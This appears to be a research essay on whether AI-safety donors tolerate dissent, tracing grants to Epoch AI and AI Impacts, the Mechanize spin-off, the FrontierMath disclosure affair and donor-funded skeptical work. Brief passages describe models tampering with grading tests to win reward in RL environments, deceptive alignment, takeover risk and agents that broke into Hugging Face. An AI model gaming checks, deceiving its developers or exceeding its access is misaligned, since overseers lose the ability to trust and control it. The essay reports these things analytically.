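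Epoch doesn't say how long the October grant has to last, so the grant could be a cut in yearly funding despite its size. The grants up to April 2025 were nearly all the money Epoch had from this donor for its general costs until October 2026. Spread over those 52 months, they come to about $5 million a year. The new grant would have to last more than four and a half years to provide less than that per year.

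Epoch's grants also grew while Coefficient Giving was increasing its funding across the field. The funder's commitments in this field roughly doubled in 2025, and it expected them to almost triple again in 2026. By Epoch's dates, Epoch received about 2.5% of the money in 2024, 2.4% in 2025 and at most 2.6% in 2026. If the $4.1 million belongs in 2025, the shares are zero, 3.6% and at most 2.6%, so they depend heavily on one uncertain date. Either way, the jump in dollars is weak evidence that the funder thinks better of Epoch than it used to, though it does count against the idea that Epoch was penalized for its dissent.

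### AI Impacts after the counterarguments

AI Impacts should be a harder test of its donors' tolerance for dissent, because Grace's October 2022 list challenged the argument that leads many of them to give. Open Philanthropy made three small grants to the group between 2016 and 2020, totaling $182,000, and another of $364,893 in June 2022, four months before the list came out. The EA Forum's estimate that four funders had given over $950,000 by July 2022 seems to leave out the June grant. Adding it brings the total to more than $1.3 million.

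The donors gave more over the next year and a half than they had in the previous eight years:

| Date | Donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $546,000 | General support |
| August 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $345,000 | Survey of AI researchers |
| Second half of 2023 | Tallinn, through the same fund | $179,000 | General support |
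| Second half of 2023 | Future of Life Institute, through the same fund | $162,000 | General support |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $620,000 | General support for two years |

These come to about $1.85 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) shows that the first was the fourth-largest grant in its round. On 22 December 2022, ten weeks after the counterarguments appeared, Stewart and Grace wrote in *December 2022 updates and fundraising* that Tallinn had "just" given AI Impacts this grant. But the assessors had been working through the second half of the year, and some may have scored AI Impacts before the counterarguments came out.

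Assessors in these rounds can publicly disown a grant that the others support, and the fund then marks it with an asterisk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recorded that two assessors did this in 2024 to a grant for the Charter Cities Institute. No assessor publicly disowned a grant in the 2022 round, or in the 2023 round that supported AI Impacts again (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). This is a small but useful piece of evidence, because assessors who are angry with a grantee have few other public ways to show it. The process also favors applicants whom at least one assessor is excited about, so a group that divides opinion can do well.

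The 2023 grants are harder to interpret because Grace's essay on slowing AI down came out on the same day as the fundraising post, and some donors who disliked the October list would have loved the December essay. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Impacts* (2023) describes its grant as general support for research on neglected questions about AI and mentions neither piece. The grants show that the list didn't make Grace unfundable, but a skeptic who had never written the essay might have fared worse.

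The survey grant is probably the weakest evidence about the funder's tolerance for dissent. In a newsletter covering July to October 2023, AI Impacts (2023) thanked Open Philanthropy for $150,000 toward the survey. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the amount as $345,000 and notes an update in March 2024, so the funder seems to have more than doubled the grant. The funder was paying for answers from thousands of researchers, which it would want whatever Grace thought of the basic AI risk case.

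### Why AI Impacts shrank

Despite these grants, AI Impacts is much smaller now. It grew from two to seven full-time staff during 2022, but it now lists the analysts it hired that year as past contributors, which leaves Grace as the only researcher. Its blog had no new posts between December 2024 and the end of October 2025.

Grace published her counterarguments in October 2022, and her team then disappeared. The timing alone might suggest a penalty. The AI Impacts donation page says that the group is "not fully funded through 2023" and that new work is being done at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but it gives no reason for either.

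MIRI's connection to AI Impacts goes back to at least 2020, although the second statement reads as if MIRI took over a failing project. Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant to AI Impacts went through MIRI, as did the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants of 2022 and 2023. MIRI is its fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that takes in donations for a project and holds them for its use. In 2024 MIRI described AI Impacts in passing as an independent group with "restricted funding", meaning money that MIRI can't spend on anything else. AI Impacts has changed offices, though. In early 2023 it moved into an office with FAR AI, another safety group, and it now works from MIRI.

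AI Impacts' own figures help explain the shortage of money. In December 2022 it had about $662,000, which it expected to last five to eight months, so it was planning to spend between $83,000 and $132,000 a month. The June 2022 grant had covered three months, at about $122,000 a month. Open Philanthropy's later grant of $620,000 had to last two years, or about $26,000 a month, roughly a fifth of the June 2022 rate.

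This is the closest either group came to a funding cut. AI Impacts had hired a team on short-term money, and the renewal was far too small to keep it. The renewal, the fund's 2023 grants and the $662,000 add up to about $1.6 million, enough for 12 to 20 months at the old rate of spending. The money would then have run out between the end of 2023 and the summer of 2024. Jeffrey Heninger, one of the analysts hired in 2022, published his last posts on the blog in July 2024. That roughly fits the estimate, but people also leave research groups for ordinary reasons.

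AI Impacts asked for money throughout 2023. In the spring it was "actively seeking" support for the rest of the year (AI Impacts 2023), by the summer it was seeking support for 2024 as well, and in the autumn it was still looking. It hadn't announced the $620,000 grant by then, so the grant probably came late in the year, after some of the staff had reason to look for other jobs.

The reason Open Philanthropy gave less per month isn't public. It may have thought the bigger team wasn't worth the cost, or it may have intended the 2022 grant as a bridge until other donors came in. Another donor, the FTX Future Fund, had given AI Impacts $250,000 and encouraged it to run the 2022 survey, but FTX collapsed before the fund paid for the survey. It cost about $30,000, and Stewart and Grace offered "the funders' share of moral credit" to anyone who would cover it. The missing sum was small, but AI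 Impacts also lost a source of future grants in a field with very few funders.

The counterarguments could also have played a part. But a donor who wanted to punish Grace would hardly have given her general support for two years and then increased the money for her survey. Tallinn and Moskovitz also supported the group in 2026, when Grace was still its lead researcher.

### What the funders have said

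Open Philanthropy's published reasons for its grants usually run to two or three sentences. Its *AI Impacts — General Support*, on the June 2022 grant, describes the group as working on strategic questions about advanced AI. For the 2023 grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that the group "works to answer questions about the future of artificial intelligence". Both descriptions add that the grant follows an earlier one and falls within the funder's work on risks from advanced AI. Neither indicates that Grace had published anything controversial between the two grants.

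The descriptions of the Epoch grants are just as dry. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* describes Epoch's work as investigating trends in machine learning and forecasting transformative AI, and the later two-year grant also covers the economic effects. Neither Coefficient Giving nor Tallinn seems to have commented publicly on Mechanize, on Sevilla's change of mind or on Grace's list. A funder could have good reasons to stay quiet, since even a friendly comment on a grantee's opinions would show other grantees that the funder is watching them.

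There also seems to be no public case of a funder refusing or reducing a grant to either group over its views, but most refusals are not made public. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, lists only the applicants it supports. Neither AI Impacts nor Epoch appears in its 2024 list or in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The 2025 round recommended just over $2 million for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and its assessors included Nate Soares, who had co-authored work with Yudkowsky at MIRI. This could suggest that the fund selects for certain views, but the two groups may not have applied. Epoch had just received $8.5 million from Open Philanthropy, and AI Impacts was already missing from the 2024 list, before Mechanize was founded.

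Losing a grant wouldn't prove that a group was penalized for its conclusions. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy ended its support for the Center for AI Safety with an "exit grant" of about $1.9 million, enough for roughly a year. It gave no public reason, and the center works to reduce existential risk from AI, one of the funder's own concerns. If Open Philanthropy had done the same to Epoch in the autumn of 2025, many people would have blamed Mechanize, perhaps wrongly.

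### How far renewals count

The grants are good evidence against the crudest kind of dictation. But Epoch's totals are weaker evidence than they appear, because Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil had all left by the time Coefficient Giving made its largest grant. That grant therefore did not pay the people whose opinions had caused the most trouble, and a donor who disliked those opinions might even have found Epoch easier to fund without them.

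Sevilla is the better example, since he stayed and the funder kept giving general support to the organization he directed. But the funder may have been paying for Epoch's data, whatever he believed. The $70,000 grant of March 2025 is a clear case, because some of the work it funded would be equally useful to an optimist. According to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements*, the grant paid partly for a tournament in which human mathematicians would attempt some of the benchmark's problems, to give a baseline for comparing AI.

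Grant records also don't show what researchers decided not to write. If an analyst at AI Impacts had drafted and shelved a harsher version of Grace's list in early 2023, when the group was looking for money every quarter, the grants would look the same. And a generous renewal for someone else might not have reassured the colleagues who tried to stop Kemp and Cremer's paper.

A grant specifically for work on these doubts would be more informative than a renewal. Epoch's closest example is a $188,558 grant from February 2023 for "worldview investigations", roughly research into the big contested questions about AI on which a funder's priorities depend. That is about 0.4% of the total from the donor's grants that name Epoch and state a purpose, though general support may have paid for much more of this research.

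## Mechanize and the pull of commercial money

In the spring of 2025, three researchers left Epoch AI, which was funded mostly by safety grants, for Mechanize, where they held shares that would gain value as AI did more of the world's work. If money influences researchers' conclusions, these shares should have made them more optimistic about AI. The dates of their publications give some idea of whether that happened.

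### From the announcement to Google

In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil promised on 17 April 2025 to bring about a fully automated economy "as soon as possible". They measured their market by total earnings, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Dyos reported that Besiroglu planned to start with white-collar work and didn't think workers had to end up worse off. He argued that wages might rise for work AI still couldn't do, and that people also get income from rents, dividends and welfare payments. That other income helps only people who own assets or whose government is generous. Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025) reported that by June Besiroglu was telling an audience in San Francisco he wanted full automation "as fast as possible".

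Mechanize says its early backers include Nat Friedman, who used to run the code-sharing site GitHub, his investing partner Daniel Gross, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, also invested.

Mechanize sells reinforcement learning environments to AI labs. An environment is a simulated workplace with a task and a way to grade the result. If the task is to fix a bug in an unfamiliar program, for example, the model gets a copy of the code and works on it until it stops or runs out of time. A grader then runs tests the model never saw and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

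The lab has the model attempt the task many times. If it passes 20 times out of 100, the average reward is 0.2, so each pass beats the average by 0.8 and each failure falls short by 0.2. The training algorithm uses these differences as weights. It adjusts the model's parameters, θ, in proportion to the average of

(R − b) ∇ log π(a)

Here R is the reward for an attempt, b is the average reward, and π(a) is the probability the model gave to the steps it took. The gradient, ∇, is the direction of change in θ that would make those steps more likely. The update makes successful sequences of steps more probable and failed ones less probable. Labs use more elaborate versions of the same principle.

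Most of the difficulty is in the grader. If the tests are sloppy, a model that tampers with them gets the same reward as one that fixes the bug, and training makes tampering more common. Mechanize therefore has a business reason to work on one problem that worries safety researchers, training that rewards the wrong behavior. That incentive covers only failures a customer would notice.

In May 2026 the company released a test called GBA Eval, according to 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press. A coding agent gets 24 hours to write, from scratch, a program that imitates Nintendo's Game Boy Advance console. Mechanize built the test because it thought public tests sometimes overrate and sometimes underrate what models can do on a whole software project. Besiroglu had also designed hard tests for AI at Epoch, but at Mechanize the same kind of work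 has a different buyer and goes directly into training.

Mechanize describes its customers only as "the leading AI labs". TechCrunch reported in September 2025, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic was already one of them.

Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* dates a $9.1 million funding round to 24 April 2026 and names three investors, including Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora and a longtime OpenAI director. SiliconANGLE (2026) credited the round to Friedman, Collison and Patel, but may have confused the early backers with the new ones. The round valued Mechanize at $500 million, counting the new cash, though that valuation was based on the sale of less than 2% of the company. Still, a founder with a tenth of the shares would have owned $50 million on paper, more than twice what Open Philanthropy had given all of Epoch AI by April 2025.

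In early August 2026 Business Insider reported, citing four people who knew of the talks, that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to license Mechanize's technology non-exclusively and hire some of its staff. According to Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, Mechanize had 35 people, so the deal would be worth more than $40 million per employee. Neither company would comment, and eWeek's *Google's $1.5 Billion AI Coding Play Could Escalate Its Fight With OpenAI* stressed that nobody had announced a completed agreement. Google had made a similar deal in July 2025, when it agreed to pay about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, another coding startup, and hired its chief executive.

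Google then completed a hiring deal, as Business Insider reported in September. According to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed him at Google DeepMind from August, and more than ten Mechanize engineers had moved there as well. Guive Assadi replaced him as chief executive, and the rest of the company was expected to carry on. IT之家 mentions $1.5 billion only as the sum under discussion and gives no final price, so it is unclear how much the founders received. Erdil is now a DeepMind researcher too. Barnett's position is less clear, because IT之家 reports that Mechanize lost its founding team but names only Besiroglu.

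### Which came first

Mechanize can't easily be the source of views that Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil published before the company existed. In April 2022, two months before Open Philanthropy's first grant to Epoch and three years before Mechanize, Barnett and Besiroglu publicly offered to bet against people who expected AGI soon. In September 2023 Barnett wrote "The possibility of an indefinite AI pause" for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, warning that a pause could go on forever and that this would be bad. The same month, Erdil and Besiroglu published a review of the arguments that AI would cause explosive economic growth. They found such growth plausible but thought high confidence in it unwarranted.

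So the founders' main opinions predate the company. The blogger thezvi, in *You Better Mechanize*, disagreed with them about nearly everything, including how far off AGI is and how hard its problems will be, but conceded that for people with those beliefs the decision to start the company looked "highly overdetermined". On this account, they started the company because of what they already believed. The people who left Epoch to sell automation were those there who feared it least, which is about what one would expect if nobody had changed their mind.

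The weeks before the launch look worse. Erdil and Barnett's essay on where AI's value will come from appeared in March 2025, less than a month before they announced a company to automate all work. The announcement, with its $60 trillion figure, turned the essay's argument about ordinary labor into a sales pitch. People rarely plan a company in four weeks, and Barnett had already left Epoch by the launch, so the planning and the writing probably overlapped. Besiroglu and Erdil were to stay at Epoch for "another month or so". Epoch's newsletter published Erdil's case for multi-decade timelines that April, after he had co-founded an AI company.

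But it is hard to see what he would have gained by distorting that forecast. An investor who believed him would have to wait about twenty years for AI to take over even remote jobs, and a founder tailoring his timelines to his investors would have picked 2030. The commercial interest fits a narrower part of the argument much better. Besiroglu thought AI still couldn't stay coherent over long projects, and Mechanize sells environments where AI can practice them. A lab that accepts the argument of its essay "Cheap RL tasks will waste compute" (RL is reinforcement learning) will buy more expensive environments. The commercial interest is therefore a much stronger reason to discount that essay than the forecast of 2045.

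After its founding, Mechanize published "The future of AI is already written" in 2025, which treats full automation as inevitable and whether to hasten it as the only choice people have. Later that year the founders wrote "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", which attacks Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's case for expecting superintelligence to kill everyone. Their main complaint was that the case makes no predictions that could prove it wrong. Both essays sound more certain than the 2023 review, which avoided high confidence, or Erdil's modest assessment in April 2025 of his own arguments against a software explosion.

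The founders' tone hardened once money depended on their view. Commercial interest is one possible cause. Another is that strangers had spent the spring calling the founders traitors, and people under attack tend to stop conceding things.

But Erdil gave his higher estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion while working for one of the companies that would be racing to cause one. His view that it is too early to pause suits his employer, but in Patel's account of their November 2026 conversation, he and Kokotajlo also agreed that America should stop antagonizing China if making superintelligence go well will require a global treaty. Such a treaty would presumably bind Google. If money were driving Erdil's forecasts, he would probably be growing less alarmed, but he has slowly become more so.

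### The FrontierMath affair

Epoch AI had run into trouble over commercial money three months before Mechanize. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a set of original problems that more than sixty mathematicians helped write. Many would take a specialist hours or days, and the best models of the time solved fewer than 2%. Epoch didn't mention OpenAI in the paper that introduced the benchmark. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 25% on FrontierMath, and Epoch revised the paper that day to thank OpenAI for its support.

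Few people noticed the new line until 18 January 2025, when Meemi, a user of the forum LessWrong, pointed out that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that many of the mathematicians hadn't known. Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied the next day that Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

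OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six mathematicians who had contributed substantially didn't know OpenAI would have exclusive access, and that most of them weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought o3's score was genuine but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. Epoch added on 23 January that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was holding back to check for cheating.

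The affair gives no sign that OpenAI influenced a result. But Epoch had signed an agreement not to tell its own contributors who was paying, and the funding stayed secret for about six weeks after the release. Nothing comparable has come to light in the safety grants to Epoch or AI Impacts. Kemp and Cremer's colleagues feared what a donor might do, whereas OpenAI's restriction was written into a contract.

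In April 2025 Epoch published its own test of the public version of OpenAI's o3 model. The model scored about 10%, far below the figure in OpenAI's announcement. Epoch offered innocent explanations for the gap, including that OpenAI might have let the model use more computation or tested it on a different set of problems. Still, Epoch published the result when it could have withheld it for fear of upsetting OpenAI, its client.

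Epoch AI now commits to disclosing any research sponsorship and any agreement that gives a company access to data, both of which it did not disclose in 2024. It still works with OpenAI, which in 2026 paid for an audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for a newer benchmark of open problems. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, funded that benchmark's pilot.

### What else Epoch sells and owns

OpenAI is one of Epoch's many clients. Epoch has also evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, built a small pilot benchmark for Anthropic, and done research for the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia. It says it charges at least as much as industry consultants do, to avoid subsidizing its clients, and spends any profit mainly on public research.

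Epoch gives a dollar amount for nearly every donation it lists but for none of these contracts, and it may leave out contracts worth less than $30,000. It says most of its money comes from grants and donations, but outsiders can't tell how much it would lose if the AI companies stopped hiring it.

Testing models for the companies that make them is the most awkward part of this business. A company that dislikes its score can hire someone else next time without ever complaining. Credit-rating agencies have the same problem with the banks whose bonds they rate. Epoch's insistence on editorial independence protects its current report, but it can't guarantee the next contract. Publishing scores for models whose makers haven't paid is a better safeguard, because readers can then check whether clients get kinder treatment.

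Epoch's semiconductor and AI stocks make sense as a hedge, but Epoch would lose money on them if governments stopped AI development, and would probably gain if Erdil and Barnett are right that an AI boom needs vastly more chips.

But a research group's newsletter is unlikely to move Nvidia's share price, so Epoch could hardly profit by slanting a forecast. Erdil also argued in that newsletter that Nvidia's growth would slow. Any real effect of the holding would be on mood, since people like to hear that what they own has a future. It is hard to say more without knowing the size of the holding.

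### The donors' shares

Some people who fund AI safety have also invested in AI companies. According to Anthropic's announcement, Jaan Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Moskovitz reportedly moved his stake, then worth about $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and led its AI work for years, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in 2025. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, the funder disclosed that he and Daniela were engaged and that her brother Dario, then at OpenAI, was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

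Critics see this as a business strategy. In October 2023 Politico reported on a program, funded by Open Philanthropy, that placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Some of the people it interviewed worried that a focus on distant catastrophes would lead to rules, such as licenses for advanced models, that protect the leading companies from competitors. Open Philanthropy had ties to two of those companies. On this theory, fear of AI raises the value of Anthropic's shares, which benefits the donors who spread that fear because they own some of them.

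The dates weaken this theory as much as they weaken the one about Mechanize. Open Philanthropy made AI safety one of its causes in 2015, six years before Anthropic was founded. Moskovitz and Tuna had also promised in 2010 to give away most of their wealth, so profits from the shares should go to charity.

Tallinn has also acted against his own investment in Anthropic. In March 2023 he signed the open letter that asked every lab, including Anthropic, to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

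That answers the charge that the donors want to get richer, but they still have an interest in Anthropic's value. If the proceeds go to philanthropy, a rise in that value means a larger budget for the philanthropists and for the researchers who live on their grants. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming dependent on those companies' valuations. Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI called in after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The next wave of giving depends on the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI.

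The donors' shares in Anthropic also make their grants to Epoch weaker evidence that they tolerate disagreement. Sevilla's view that AI should arrive sooner conflicts with their fears about AI but could benefit their investments. If TechCrunch was right about Mechanize's customers, Moskovitz and Tallinn had invested in a company that was buying from founders whom other safety advocates called traitors. A harder test is whether these donors tolerate the view that nobody should be building such AI systems at all, since that conclusion would cost them the most. Tallinn passes this test because he has long funded Yudkowsky's institute, which holds that view.

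Selling the shares once the companies go public would weaken the financial tie. But people who expect AI to transform the economy have good reason to expect the shares to rise in value, and selling would give up those gains and the grants they would pay for.

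## Other skeptical results paid for by safety funders

Safety donors have funded a good deal of work skeptical of AI catastrophe besides that of AI Impacts and Epoch AI. They asked for some of it. Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest to find arguments that might change its mind, and it hired outsiders to criticize a report on AI risk by one of its analysts. Other skeptical work came from researchers on ordinary grants or fellowships who had not been asked to disagree.

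A critic who answers a funder's call for criticism risks nothing by being harsh. Ordinary grants are a harder test of independence, because a researcher who reaches an unwelcome conclusion may need money from the same funder next year.

Work counts as a case only if its safety funding is publicly documented and its conclusion fits one of the five meanings of "skeptical". These range from "catastrophe is very unlikely" to "the benefits of moving fast outweigh the risk". Two well-known candidates, a study of human extinction by the think tank RAND and a trial of AI coding tools by METR, each fail one of these conditions.

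### Outside reviews of Carlsmith's report

Joseph Carlsmith wrote one of the most detailed statements of the danger while he was an analyst at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the argument into six premises about the world by 2070. He gave each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI that plans and acts on its own (65%).
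2. People have strong incentives to build it (80%).
3. Building versions that behave as intended is much harder than building flawed ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the flawed versions seek power over people in very damaging ways (65%).
5. The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

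Open Philanthropy then asked outsiders to review the draft. Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* has twelve entries, with his replies inserted in the comments. The reviewers include philosophers, safety researchers and two anonymous computer scientists or engineers. Nate Soares of MIRI put the probability of catastrophe above 75%, David Thorstad put it below one in a million, and several others put it below 1%.

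Soares objected that any estimate that needs six things to go wrong will tend to come out low, because people who are unsure about a step rarely give it a probability close to 100%. Someone who gives every step 60% ends up below 5%, and someone who gives every step 90% ends up at 53%. If disaster happens unless several things go right, the argument should list those things instead, and the same uncertainty would then raise the estimate. Another reviewer similarly complained that Carlsmith should have asked how likely the world was to reach a state where catastrophe is very improbable, rather than how likely it was to avoid a catastrophe by 2070.

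This is a fair warning about how people fill in such lists, but it doesn't show that the low estimates are wrong. Multiplying the steps' conditional probabilities is valid if they are right, and a reviewer who thinks one step is nearly impossible has a reason to give an estimate near zero.

The public record doesn't show whether the twelve were paid, or how much, but it does show that Open Philanthropy later paid Good Judgment $231,000 under a contract. Good Judgment runs panels of "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. The superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's report, made their own predictions for each of his questions and estimated the chance that AGI would cause extinction or something as bad. Their estimates were mostly lower than his, and he added their reviews to the public list in October 2023.

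The funder paid for a second opinion on its own analyst's work, got a more skeptical one and published it. But Good Judgment sells forecasts to many clients, so displeasing this one would hardly have put it out of business. Thorstad was also working at an institute that Open Philanthropy supported.

### The essay contest

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for six essays that might change how it thought about AI. The FTX Future Fund had started a similar contest with more prize money before FTX collapsed, and Open Philanthropy hoped that people who had begun essays for that contest would now publish them. Under the rules, entrants had to estimate either the probability that AGI would exist by January 2043 or, assuming AGI would arrive by 2070, the probability that humans would lose control of it and suffer an existential catastrophe.

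Open Philanthropy had its own employees judge the essays. It kept their names secret so that nobody could write to please a particular judge, but it published the range of their estimates, which ran from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and from about 5% to 50% for catastrophe. Two-thirds of the marks went to considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and one-third to clearer concepts. The rules did not favor essays that argued for less danger, so an essay that argued for more could also have won.

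None of the winners seems to have done so. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named the six out of 135 entries:

- Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow ($50,000) argued that financial markets don't expect transformative AI, whether good or disastrous, in the next 30 years.
- Quintin Pope ($50,000) argued that human evolution is no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a point at which AI's abilities leap ahead and the training that made it behave well stops working.
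- David Wheaton ($37,500) put the chance of "deceptive alignment" arising by default below 1%. A deceptively aligned AI pretends to share its developers' goals until it no longer needs to.
- Zach Freitas-Groff ($37,500) took a starting probability for an AI takeover from the record of comparable events.
- Michael Cohen ($25,000) argued that AI trained only to imitate people is probably safe. He has warned elsewhere that AI trained to maximize rewards might not be.
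- Alex Bates ($25,000) argued that the usual estimates of the risk are too high because of how people combine uncertain numbers.

The markets essay is about slow progress. Pope, Wheaton and Cohen each disputed one route to disaster without ruling out others. Freitas-Groff and Bates come closest to saying that catastrophe is possible but much less likely than the judges thought.

**Interest rates.** The essay on markets was the most disputed. It starts from a standard formula for the real interest rate, which can be written

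r = ρ + δ + θg

Here ρ is how impatient people are, δ is the yearly chance that everyone dies, g is the growth rate of consumption, and θ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer later have little reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have none, so in either case borrowers must offer higher interest rates to attract savings. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1, growth is 2% and there is no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. If investors came to expect growth of 30% a year, the rate would rise to 31%. If they expected ordinary growth and a 10% yearly chance of extinction, it would rise to 13%. Long-term real rates in early 2023 were far below both figures. So either investors are badly wrong, and someone could make a fortune by betting against them, or transformative AI is not close.

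The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had published a rebuttal when the essay first appeared, and he could not see why the judges rated it so highly. Other readers thought it proved something everybody knew, since few investors took AGI seriously at the time. Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, thought it was worthwhile to test an obvious belief precisely. But he doubted the essay's prediction about interest rates, because investors excited about AI might rush to lend and invest, which would push rates down.

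Ted Sanders, who had also entered the contest, defended the essay. He argued that people with a lot of money at stake were betting against AGI, and that this was some evidence even if such people are often wrong. He added that Google, which knew more about AI than most investors, had more people working on advertising than on AGI.

The objection from ignorance seems to me the strongest of these, because a market price reflects only what traders have thought about.

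Bates's essay started an argument about how to average forecasts. He combined many people's survey answers about the steps leading to disaster using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme pessimists less weight than an ordinary average does. For forecasts of 1% and 40%, the ordinary average is 20.5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 7.6%. Zach Stein-Perlman thought the headline figure should be the ordinary average, which was 9.7% for Bates's data.

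Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, defended the geometric mean because it has done best on other forecasting questions. He thought Bates's worse error was treating the answers at each step as independent. Suppose one forecaster gives 90% to each of two steps and another gives 10% to each. Multiplying each person's answers gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Shuffling the answers, so that one person's first number may be multiplied by the other's second, lowers the average to 25%. People who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others, and shuffling removes that correlation.

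Chris Leong asked whether the contest had made Open Philanthropy less worried. Schukraft replied that the staff had no single view, and that the essays had not moved the judges' views "a ton". The judges wanted the best challenges to their beliefs, so the winners were unsurprisingly more skeptical than the judges. Another reader pointed out that the rules had promised to reward essays that changed a judge's thinking. The judges also said they disagreed with some of the conclusions they had rewarded, without saying which, so the winners' influence is hard to trace.

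The contest does show that the funder was willing to publicly reward people who doubted its case. Stein-Perlman worried that Open Philanthropy's prestige would lead readers to trust essays he considered weak, the reverse of Thorstad's complaint about donors' money. But Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) records a total award of $225,000, about a thirtieth of the general support the same funder gave Epoch AI that April. Entrants also wrote before they were paid, so the prizes are weak evidence of how someone who already depends on a grant behaves.

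### The forecasting tournament

Alongside the contest, Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for what the funder called the best recent challenge to its own views on AI. The institute had run a tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. Participants made their own predictions, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. They could earn money for accuracy and good arguments.

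The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so it asked participants to predict what the others would say and paid those who came closest. The idea is that people who understand others' reasoning probably have better judgment, which is plausible but unproven for questions about the distant future.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert saw a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%. They disagreed most about AI. The AI experts gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while the superforecasters gave 0.38%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to about 1% when they assumed that AGI or something similar would exist by 2070, so expecting AI to come later doesn't fully explain their low estimate.

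Among the results safety donors have rewarded, this one comes closest to the view that catastrophe is very unlikely. But when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the threats, the superforecasters gave AI the largest share, as the experts did.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. They thought this was consistent with people looking for evidence to support what they already believed. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

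The two groups differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed through months of debate were probably more worried about catastrophe than most. But some participants complained that a number of the superforecasters knew little about AI and hardly tried. Forecasting also closed a month before ChatGPT came out.

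Question wording could also have a large effect. In a survey of the public that the institute ran alongside the tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% when the question used percentages and one in 15 million when it used odds with examples of rare events. Wording presumably affects practiced forecasters less, but nobody had checked how much less.

In 2025 the institute could grade 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported that both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters by more:

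| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Actual score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

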